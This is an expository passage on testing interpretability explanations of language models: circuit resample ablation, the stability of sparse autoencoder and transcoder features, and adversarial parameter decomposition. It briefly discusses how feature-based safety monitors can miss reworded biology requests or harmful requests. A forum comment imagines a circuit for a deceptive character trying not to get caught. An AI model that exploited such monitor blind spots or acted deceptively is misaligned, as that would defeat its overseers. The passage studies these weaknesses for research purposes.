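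- Indirect object: after "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the next word should be "Tiffany".
- Greater-than: after "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", the next two digits should be higher than 94.
- Docstring: the documentation of a Python function describes the function's parameters in order, and the model has to name the next one.

Components of a language model add their outputs to a running total, which later components take as input. Each circuit is a list of connections between components, and the claim is that these connections are enough to do the task. To test this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the model on one sentence but replaced everything that travelled along connections outside the circuit with what the model had computed for a second sentence. This is called resample ablation. If the circuit is enough to do the task, the choice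 of second sentence should not matter.

For each task they took 1,000 sentences and 1,000 replacement sentences and combined them in every possible way, which gave a million pairs. For each pair they measured the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's. If the model gives word i a probability of pi and the circuit gives it qi, then:

KL divergence = Σ pi ln(pi / qi), summed over all words i

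When the model is almost certain of one word, the divergence is roughly −ln q, where q is the circuit's probability for that word. In the indirect-object task, the average divergence was 5.15, which would mean the circuit gave the right name a probability of about 1 in 170. The largest was 14.64, which would mean a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million.

### How much did the pairing matter?

These figures make the circuits look hopeless, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had paired sentences more freely than the original researchers did. In the original indirect-object tests, the two sentences had the same place and object and differed only in the names. In the greater-than tests they had the same event and century, and in the docstring tests they differed only in parameter names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran a million pairs of this matched kind for each task:

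| Task | Mean, free pairs | Maximum, free pairs | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The free pairing accounts for nearly 90% of the average mismatch in the indirect-object task, but only about 40% of the maximum. For the docstring circuit, matching the pairs lowers the maximum mismatch by just 17%. The greater-than circuit does well once the pairs match.

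Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairs by citing the published account of the indirect-object circuit. In that account, some attention heads find names, some detect that a name has occurred twice and some suppress the repeated name. None of these steps depends on the place or the object, so a replacement sentence about a different place should not disrupt the circuit.

That is a fair test of the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters, but a less fair test of the narrower claim that the circuit picks out the right name when everything else about the sentence stays the same. In the worst free pair, the replacement sentence had Daniel giving a drink after Samuel and Adam went to the garden. The circuit's top answer was "them", which would fit as the ending of that sentence. The parts outside the circuit had apparently brought in enough of the replacement sentence to produce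 its ending.

This excuse is less plausible for the matched pairs. One pair uses an ordinary sentence from the task's own template, in which Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital and Steven gives a kiss to someone. GPT-2 predicts "Alicia", but the circuit assigns almost all the probability to "Steven", even though the names in the replacement sentence are Jacob, Jose and Amber.

### Kisses, necklaces and high numbers

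The indirect-object dataset has eight objects to give, and two of them, the kiss and the necklace, account for six of the ten worst free pairs and seven of the ten worst matched pairs. By chance they would account for about a quarter. The circuit also did especially badly on sentences with these objects across the whole sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences and become active when romance is involved, but they have not found those parts.

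Romance may not be quite the right description, because the other four of the ten worst free pairs are all about a basketball. In all ten, someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, and the replacement sentence has only male names. The missing parts might therefore have more to do with gender. The evidence is weak because the ten pairs use only six different sentences, but a further test with new names and objects could check this idea.

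For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst free pairs use the same replacement, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even when the function it was supposed to complete had no such parameter.

The greater-than circuit's worst cases were more predictable. They combine a late year such as 1694 with a replacement year ending in 01. Only five two-digit numbers are allowed after 94, compared with 98 after 01. If the model spread its probability evenly over the allowed numbers in each case, the divergence between the two predictions would be ln(98/5), or about 3. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say people could have worked this out in advance. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's, so a large divergence need not mean a wrong answer.

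But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the replacement years in the matched pairs also end in 01, and the divergence for those pairs never exceeded 0.60. Mixing up different events or centuries must cause some of the problem.

### Which circuit, and which test?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the way researchers test a circuit can hide this kind of failure. The team extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models of different sizes. A strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. The lenient test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it restored connections that the explanation had left out.

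Bayat Makou and colleagues also varied how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but repeating the search with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. A circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too, and the connections that most of the circuits shared accounted for nearly all of the performance in every model except the smallest. So the explanation changed with the choice of ordinary text, although there is no good evidence that the model used different mechanisms. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit unpredictably, and offers a method for finding circuits that provably stay the same under a limited number of such changes.

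Researchers may also reject the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods, each run 30 times per task. Sometimes a circuit scored higher on the usual faithfulness measures but did worse on held-out examples than another circuit the search had already found. How often this happened depended on what the researchers put in place of the parts they removed.

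### Stand-ins for parts of a model

Large models have too many entangled activations for people to read directly, so researchers often train a second network to approximate part of the model. One kind is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis used on an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 rebuilds 768 activations from a few active features out of 24,576. Another kind, the transcoder, takes the input to one of the model's processing blocks and is trained to reproduce the block's output, also using only a few features at a time. Each feature gets a label, such as "mold growth", based on the texts that activate it, and people read the labels as an account of what the model is doing.

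Ideally, a sentence's most active features stay the same when it is reworded without changing its meaning. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff tested this in September 2026 on five families of openly available models. In the mildest version of the test, they replaced one word with a synonym from a standard dictionary. They then compared the lists of the 20 most active features before and after the change, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

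Suppose that the two lists share 15 features. Each list has 5 more of its own, so there are 25 different features altogether and the index is 15/25 = 0.6. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Averaged over each model's layers, the results for one synonym were:

| Model | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
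| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | not tested |

An index of 0.79 means the lists share almost 18 of their 20 features, and 0.37 means they share about 11. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder fell to 0.13, or fewer than 5 shared features.

Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings of a sentence and noted the lowest and highest value of each. These ranges define a box, which they searched for the point that changed the top features most. The overlaps are therefore not between pairs of real sentences. If one rewording gives the activations (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1) and (0, 0), which perhaps no sentence would produce. With hundreds of activations, most of the box may consist of such points.

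The same limitation applies to their main example, a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, in which "somebody" may replace "someone". Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels, but all four dropped out of the top eight at the worst point in the box. A safety monitor that relied on those labels would have missed the biology at that point, but this does not show that typing "somebody" would fool it.

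Another reason not to blame the stand-in for every change is that GPT-2 itself changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements. If the model processes two sentences differently, a faithful account of it should differ between them too.

### Proving a limit on the error

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured something that does not depend on whether the model is stable. They gave the stand-in and the part it replaces the same activations and asked how far apart the two outputs could be. For a sparse autoencoder S, they looked for the smallest number δ such that:

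|Hi − S(H)i| ≤ δ, for every activation i and every point H in the box

For a transcoder, the output of the model's own block replaces H on the left. This is a worst-case error over all inputs in the box.

Nobody can check every point in the box, but δ can be bounded from below and above. Suppose part of a model computes x² and its stand-in computes x, for x from 0 to 1. At x = 0.3 the outputs differ by 0.21, so δ is at least 0.21. Both outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so δ is at most 1. The true value is 0.25, at x = 0.5. In Ladner and Althoff's work, an automatic attack finds the lower bound, and a verification program computes the upper bound from whole ranges of activations at once. The program also tracks how the two outputs vary together, which the calculation above does not do, but its bound can still be too high.

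In an early layer of GPT-2, the typical proven bound for the sparse autoencoder was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's own activations. The bound was much higher in later layers. The lower bounds also rose there, so the verifier's caution was not the only cause.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder for one middle layer of GPT-2, penalising large errors anywhere in the box. The proven bound fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also activated fewer features on an ordinary input, about 14 instead of 74, but it rebuilt ordinary activations slightly less well.

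It did little to stabilise the features. The verifier could guarantee a place on the list throughout the box for only two or three of the top 20. The others might stay, but this is unproven. Only 14 features are active on average, so a list of 20 must often include inactive ones, which makes the overlap harder to interpret after retraining. Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2, which is reasonable given the 21% figure but hard to confirm from the overlap alone.

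The guarantee covers one layer at a time. Extending it to the whole model would require the range of each block's outputs to fit inside the next block's box, and the boxes for the retrained layer are still about five times too small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out a similar guarantee for circuits, that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the network's for every input in a small region around each chosen example. Proofs like these come close to meeting the last of the five demands, but they rule out only large mismatches between the explanation and the network, so the network itself could still make mistakes.

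### Real sentences, silent features

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten texts similar to examples that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature also responded to the new texts. Most features usually did. But of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer.

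Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts had failed to activate features because they were poor imitations. They asked people to compare the failed texts with each feature's genuine examples, without saying which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. The features had therefore failed to activate on good imitations.

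About 6% of features is not many, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four-fifths of their original sample, including features that were too rare to test. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to only some harmful requests, a monitor that treats the feature's inactivity as a sign of safety will miss the others.

Rare features seem to be the least reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 that keep only the k highest-scoring features. They rephrased texts and measured how often active features stayed active. Rare features stayed active 65% of the time in a small autoencoder and 59% of the time in a larger one with a higher k. Features active on at least half of all inputs stayed active between 96% and nearly 100% of the time.

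This happens because a slight change of wording can push a feature past the cutoff. If k is 128, for example, a feature that falls from 128th to 129th place is no longer active, even though its score has hardly changed. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time after rephrasing, compared with less than 1% for those farthest above it. When Huang and colleagues varied k and the number of features separately, nearly all of the decline came from raising k.

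Raising k also made the autoencoder better at reconstructing activations, so anyone choosing between autoencoders by average error would have picked the ones with less reliable rare features. Huang and colleagues partly fixed this by training the active features to stay ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes, which raised the figure for rare features by almost 9 percentage points. Some rare features may represent a particular word, and those should stop activating when rewording removes that word.

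### When the data shift

A stand-in can also go out of date. Training picks directions for its features that suit the text in the training data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, compared the 64 main directions of each stand-in with the 64 directions that the model used most on new text. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap, their figures for a GPT-2 transcoder work out as follows:

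| Text | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.73 |
| Newer web pages | 0.70 |
| Financial filings | 0.25 |
| Prompts designed to cause hallucinations | 0.22 |

Newer web pages made little difference, but company accounts made a large one. The geometry fits sparse autoencoders less well, because the GPT-2 autoencoder had an overlap of only about 0.26 even on familiar text.

Misaligned directions can make an explanation misleading even when the list of active features is correct. In one prompt where GPT-2 should predict "American", the three most important features of the original transcoder together favoured unrelated words over nationalities. After Lim and colleagues rotated and refitted the transcoder's directions using about 2,000 sets of activations from the new kind of text, the same three features favoured nationalities. The procedure takes half a second for GPT-2 and does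 not change any feature's activity.

Overlap is only an indirect measure of faithfulness, though. On the hallucination prompts, replacing the real output with the original transcoder's raised GPT-2's average prediction error by just 0.047, which lowers the probability of the right word by about 5%. And when Lim and colleagues made the directions match perfectly, without the refitting step, removing the most important features affected the model's predictions less than before. The full procedure left some mismatch but did better on both measures.

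### Worst cases inside the scope

People who find the adversarial standard too strict can object that a researcher who studied general web text made no claim about financial filings. They can make a similar objection about points in Ladner and Althoff's box that don't correspond to any sentence. These results limit where the explanations apply, provided that the researchers who proposed them did not claim a wider scope.

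The same reply does not work for the Alicia and Steven example, because the published circuit was supposed to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences from that template, and the matched replacement followed the original researchers' own rules. A label that says what a feature responds to also covers new text on the same subject. In these cases, searching for the worst input tests the explanation on text it was meant to cover, so a bad mismatch means that some part of the claim must be given up.

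The indirect-object circuit may fail on only a small share of inputs. Its divergence from GPT-2 was below 2.5 on 99% of the matched pairs, and someone could defend that as a claim about most sentences. Such a claim also takes fairly few samples to check. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of half a percentage point, but no such calculation gives an upper bound on the maximum.

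This kind of search is also less demanding than the adversarial standard. GPT-2 got the sentence about Alicia right, so a researcher looking only for inputs on which the model fails would have missed it. The explanation failed the mildest of the five demands, predicting behaviour on ordinary unseen inputs, and an average would hide that failure. A random sample of 100 matched pairs would have had about a 90% chance of containing no divergence above 3.85, less than half the largest that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found.

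## A small language model and the question of how strict a test should be

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested circuits that other researchers had published. Researchers can also look for damaging cases while they are still working out an explanation, and revise it until it holds up. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did this with a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, uses an automatic adversary to search for damaging cases, but they argue that such an adversary can be too strict.

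The adversary leaves the text unchanged and looks for the most damaging way to ablate, or remove, supposedly unimportant parts of the model. The results are therefore relevant to only part of the debate about adversarial inputs.

### Splitting the weights into parts

The model has four layers and about 67 million weights, which is tiny for a language model in 2026. Its layers contain 24 large matrices of weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of much simpler ones, called rank-one matrices, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. A rank-one matrix with the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), for example, turns two inputs into two outputs like this:

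first output = 3 × (x1 + 2x2)

second output = 1 × (x1 + 2x2)

Each output of a rank-one part is a multiple of the same weighted sum of its inputs, so the part can respond to only one input pattern and produce only one output pattern. This makes it a good candidate for a piece that people can understand on its own. The researchers allowed for 38,912 parts, but the finished decomposition uses only about 10,000, and about 205 for a typical token.

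A second network gives every part an importance score between 0 and 1 for each token of a text. A part that scores 1 has to stay, while removing some or all of a part that scores 0 should make no difference to the output. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model that has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing this fact should not make the model's predictions worse on an unrelated text.

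For a part with score g, a test keeps this fraction of it:

fraction kept = g + (1 − g) × r

The adversary or a random number generator can set r anywhere between 0 and 1. A part with a score of 1 stays whole whatever r is, while a part with a score of 0 can shrink to nothing.

Training adjusts the parts and the second network together. It favours low scores, so that few parts count as important, and penalises any KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the removals. The parts must also add up to the original weights, except for a small remainder in each matrix, which the tests treat as one more unimportant part.

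### Removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unimportant parts be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose a model picks the word with the highest score, and "her" leads "the" by 3 points. One part adds 8 points to "the" and another subtracts 8 points from it. Removing both parts leaves "her" ahead by 3, but removing only the part that subtracts points makes "the" win by 5. A test that always removes both would count them as unimportant, even though the model's answer depends on their cancelling each other out.

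Nobody can try every combination, because 300 parts, each present or absent, allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The researchers therefore try some combinations at random and use the adversary to search for harmful ones. The adversary follows the gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do, but adjusts the values of r instead of the pixels. When the researchers left the adversary out of training, a later search could find removals that made the predictions worse than random ones.

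### The princess lost her crown

Given the words "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that would still lead to "her". When the set only had to work with everything else removed, six parts were enough. When it also had to withstand random and adversarial removals, the search kept 150. The probability of "her" depended heavily on what happened to the other parts:

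| Treatment of the other parts | Six parts | 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed partly, at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", where the model predicts what comes next. The other two respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

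This short explanation has some support. When the researchers removed just one of the four gender parts from the complete model, its top prediction changed to "his". The six parts also work on a sentence that the search had not used, "The lady lost her crown", where they again give "her" a probability of 0.895. With random partial removals, however, that probability falls to 0.275, so the explanation is much less secure on the new sentence, even without an adversary.

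For "The prince lost his crown", the search again found six parts, but the four that carry gender were less specific than those for the princess sentence and also responded in female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the prince's six parts, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless the text contradicts this. People can test that idea on other sentences, so the short explanation is useful even though it failed against the adversary.

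### What the six parts leave out

The six parts can produce "her" by themselves, but the claim that the other parts don't matter is false. Narrowing its scope would not make that claim true, because it fails on the very sentence being explained. According to Goodfire's researchers, the six parts do not suppress other routes through the model that lead to different words. In the complete model, other parts suppress those routes, much as the part that takes 8 points away from "the" does in the example above.

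The complete model leaves a probability of 0.414 for words other than "her". The six parts leave only 0.105, and the 150 parts leave almost nothing when the rest are removed. The search selected parts that gave "her" a high probability, not parts that matched the complete model's probability, so neither set explains why the model is unsure. A result of 1.000 is therefore not a perfect score, because the model itself gives "her" a much lower probability.

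The 150 parts are not a complete account either, since the adversary still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. A harsher test might lower it further, because the researchers used searches of only four steps in the princess experiments and let the adversary remove only parts that were active on the sentence. They also don't claim to understand the 150 parts. They traced the two main routes and didn't examine most of the others. So far, the stricter test has given them a more accurate list of what matters, but not much more understanding of how it works.

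A second example gives better evidence that the mild test misleads people. After "< u , v", the model has to close the bracket, and it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed a group of attention parts in the second layer from the complete model, the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same kind of parts from their explanation of the prediction, which had 158 parts. The probability fell to 0.021 when the adversary acted on everything outside the explanation, but stayed at about 1 in the mild test, where everything outside was removed. A researcher who used only the mild test would have dismissed parts that the real model needs. This result is hard to blame on an unreasonable adversary, because the drop to 0.015 occurred without one.

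Bushnaq and colleagues infer that many circuits in the research literature are probably unfaithful too, since other researchers often find circuits without using an adversary. This worry is reasonable and fits the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. But the detailed evidence comes from a few short prompts in one small model, and a search over a single prompt can more easily find a shortcut that happens to work than a search over hundreds.

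### A hundred parts for doubling a number

The researchers favour a strict test mainly because a mild one would accept explanations that have nothing to do with how a model works. For example, a network that only doubles its input has a single weight, 2. Suppose its training data contain 100 different numbers, and someone invents a separate part for each number, with a weight of 2. The part for the number 3 counts as important only when the input is 3. One last part, with a weight of −198, brings the total to 2 and never counts as important.

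This decomposition looks excellent under the mild test. The parts add up to the network's weight, each input needs only one part, and that part gives exactly the right answer when the others are gone. Yet it describes a network with a hundred special mechanisms, when the real one has a single general rule. If the part for 5 stays in place while the input is 3, the mistake becomes obvious:

(2 + 2) × 3 = 12

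Goodfire's version of the argument is more extreme. Someone who had never looked inside the model could invent a part for each training text that produces the right output. The result would be a lookup table, which would not help with a new text.

The lookup table shows why parts should be removable in any combination, but not that anyone has to look for the worst combination, because nearly any random removal in the doubling example would give a badly wrong answer. The case for an adversary depends more on the experiments. Random removals made the six-part explanation of "her" look even better than before, and pruning the model with random removals left a set of 14 parts that still failed completely against the adversary.

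Another reason for strictness is that researchers want to combine explanations. They can study only a few texts at a time, but they hope to build up from single sentences to pronouns in general, and eventually to the whole model. Let S1 be the parts that explain the output on text x1, and S2 the parts that explain the output on text x2. If the explanations combine properly, then using both sets together should still give the right output on each text:

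output on x1 using S1 and S2 ≈ output on x1 using S1

output on x2 using S1 and S2 ≈ output on x2 using S2

The invented doubling parts fail this test, because the parts for 3 and 5 together multiply every number by 4. The larger explanations for the princess and the prince contain 150 and 160 parts and share 95, so together they contain 215. If the explanations combine, those 215 parts should still give "her" for the princess and "his" for the prince. The researchers say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined this way across the whole model.

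### Noise that an adversary can line up

A fully strict test would also reject explanations that seem good. Goodfire's researchers describe a theoretical case in which a model contains more circuits than neurons. Only a few circuits are in use at any time, but the unused ones overlap with them and add a little noise. The noise is harmless because its effects on the output tend to cancel out.

Some made-up numbers show what an adversary can do with this. Suppose that "her" leads the next word by 1 point because of the circuits in use. There are also 400 unused circuits. Half of them add 0.01 to the lead, and the other half subtract 0.01, so together they have no effect. The adversary removes the 200 that help:

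new lead = 1 − 200 × 0.01 = −1

"Her" is no longer the top prediction, even though no single unused circuit accounted for more than a hundredth of its lead. If a coin toss decided whether to remove each circuit, the lead would typically change by only about 0.1. The chance of losing the whole lead this way is less than one in a billion trillion.

The problem gets worse as models grow. With n unused circuits that each contribute noise of size ε, the harm done by the two kinds of removal is roughly:

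worst removal = εn / 2

typical random removal = ε√n / 2

The adversary therefore does √n times as much harm as chance, which is 20 times as much with 400 circuits and 100 times as much with 10,000.

In their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic call the unwanted connections behind this kind of noise "interference weights", and describe them as real connections that are essentially noise. Such interference may also help to cause adversarial inputs, as Gorton and Lewis argue. A later note in the journal defines interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. An explanation can leave out the irrelevant connections without loss, but a person looking for failures may need to know about the harmful ones.

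Bushnaq and colleagues respond by limiting the adversary. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must make the same removals for every text in a batch. Noise that pushes towards "her" in one sentence may push away from it in another, so removals that help the adversary in one sentence will usually not help it in the rest. In the example with 400 circuits, suppose the direction of each circuit's push varies at random across 128 sentences. The adversary's best single choice of removals would then reduce the lead by only about 0.14 on average, instead of 2. A systematic mistake in the decomposition would still show up, because the same removals would do harm in many sentences.

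They justify this limit by how people use a decomposition. Someone who wants a model to forget what it knows about biology might remove the parts that matter only in texts about biology. A choice made for that reason would line up the noise in a sentence about a princess only by an extraordinary coincidence. Even then, the model would go wrong on that sentence and few others.

In a footnote, the researchers concede to the stricter view that the unused circuits contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They think the omission is usually worthwhile because it makes the description far shorter, and the description still predicts almost every case that people care about. On this view, the short description is limited but not wrong, provided nobody claims that the unused circuits have no effect.

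### How strict, and for what purpose?

The finished decomposition does not come close to full robustness. The researchers let the adversary search for longer and longer on a batch of 128 texts, and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the predictions much worse than uniform guessing by removing only what is classed as unimportant in the decomposition.

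Some of the failure presumably comes from real defects in the decomposition rather than from noise, since the adversary had to use the same removals throughout the batch. The researchers think considerably more robustness is achievable, although they don't expect or want it to be complete.

Part of the strictness may also come from how the researchers divide up the model. If two parts always work together as one mechanism, it makes little sense to require that people be able to remove one and keep the other. In the earlier example, the parts that add 8 points to "the" and take 8 away might be halves of a single mechanism that does nothing on this sentence. The researchers group parts into larger mechanisms only after training, so the adversary can split up pairs that belong together. They don't know how much this adds to the strictness.

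They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest basing it on the intended use, including which removals people are likely to make and on which texts. If the decomposition works for nearly all of those, failures elsewhere may not matter. They also suggest rating each part's importance on a sliding scale instead of classing it as important or not. Someone could then choose a short, rough explanation of "her" or a longer, more accurate one from the same decomposition.

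The researchers also tried using their explanation to edit the model. They found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rewrote its output so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with fairly small side effects. Ordinary retraining on 947 examples did better on both the surrounding text and text in general, while retraining on only 10 examples did better on the surrounding text but worse in general. The researchers say they picked an easy case. Still, it shows how people can judge an explanation by its use, because anyone making such an edit can measure the side effects directly and doesn't need a guarantee about every possible removal.

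A comparison with transcoders, which stand in for a model's processing blocks, shows both a drawback and a benefit of strictness. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, the best ones raised the prediction error by 0.18, while the decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42. But when the errors of one transcoder could flow into the next, transcoders trained on the original activations raised the error by about 3, while the decomposition did about as well as before. Someone who will use a stand-in only under its training conditions may prefer the more accurate transcoder, but there is good reason to prefer the decomposition if the conditions are uncertain.

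A weakness of setting strictness by use is that people don't always know the uses in advance. Suppose a company removes a model's knowledge of biology and releases the model, and someone else then retrains it. Retraining searches for changes to the weights that improve some score, so it could find combinations that nobody would find by chance. An argument based on how unlikely a random removal is would then offer little reassurance.

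### Parts that are always in use

When the researchers announced the method on an internet forum, one reader doubted that it would find the mechanisms that matter most. The method looks for parts that are important on only a few tokens, but the reader expected the most important circuits to be useful on many. For example, a circuit for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might rarely be active in a model's early training, but become active much more often in later training if it were driving dangerous behaviour. The reader saw no clear way around this problem, though they would not have been surprised if rarely used parts could satisfactorily explain small models.

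One of the researchers replied that the method can find parts that are nearly always in use. In the second layer, for example, it found a pair of parts that makes the model attend to recent tokens, and each is important on more than 96% of tokens. But the researcher agreed that the method would have trouble telling circuits apart if many in the same layer were active on every token. In theory it should still separate circuits that are active very often, as long as they are not always active together, but it was unknown whether it could do so in practice.

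This objection concerns what the test leaves out, so making the test stricter would not help. If two circuits are important everywhere, the adversary may never touch either of them, and a decomposition that lumps them together can pass.

A strict test also doesn't single out one explanation. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and compared each part with its closest match in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, compared with 1 for identical parts and about 0.01 for untrained ones. The researchers suspect that many decompositions may be equally faithful, much as Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fitted one small network.

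### From ablations to inputs

Some of this also applies to the debate about adversarial inputs. The claim that the other parts do not matter is about every combination of removals, just as the claim that this network always checks nesting is about every string, so one counterexample refutes either. Whether either claim holds also depends on which removals or inputs it covers.

The limit on the adversary suggests a similar limit for inputs. Researchers could require an explanation to predict changes that mislead a network on many inputs, but not changes tuned to a single one. Pearce and colleagues, for example, misled digit classifiers by adding the same mask to many images. Such a test would be more likely to reveal something systematic about the network and less likely to reject an explanation for ignoring noise.

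But when an ablation breaks the prediction of "her", the model itself hasn't failed, because the unaltered version still predicts "her" and is the only one users will encounter. An explanation could survive every possible removal on ordinary text and still leave researchers unable to predict what the model will do with unusual text. For example, if a parenthesis classifier's first-symbol check never affects its answers in training, even a perfect adversary would find the check unimportant there. The parts of a decomposition must add up to the network's weights, so the check would still be somewhere among them, perhaps in the remainder. Researchers would know where to look, but the test would give them no reason to look.

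The argument for leniency is also weaker for inputs than for removals. Bushnaq and colleagues can dismiss a removal that would never happen by chance, because normally only researchers remove parts of a model, and they have no reason to choose the worst combination. But anyone who can type text into a model can choose its input, and some people will look for the most harmful one.
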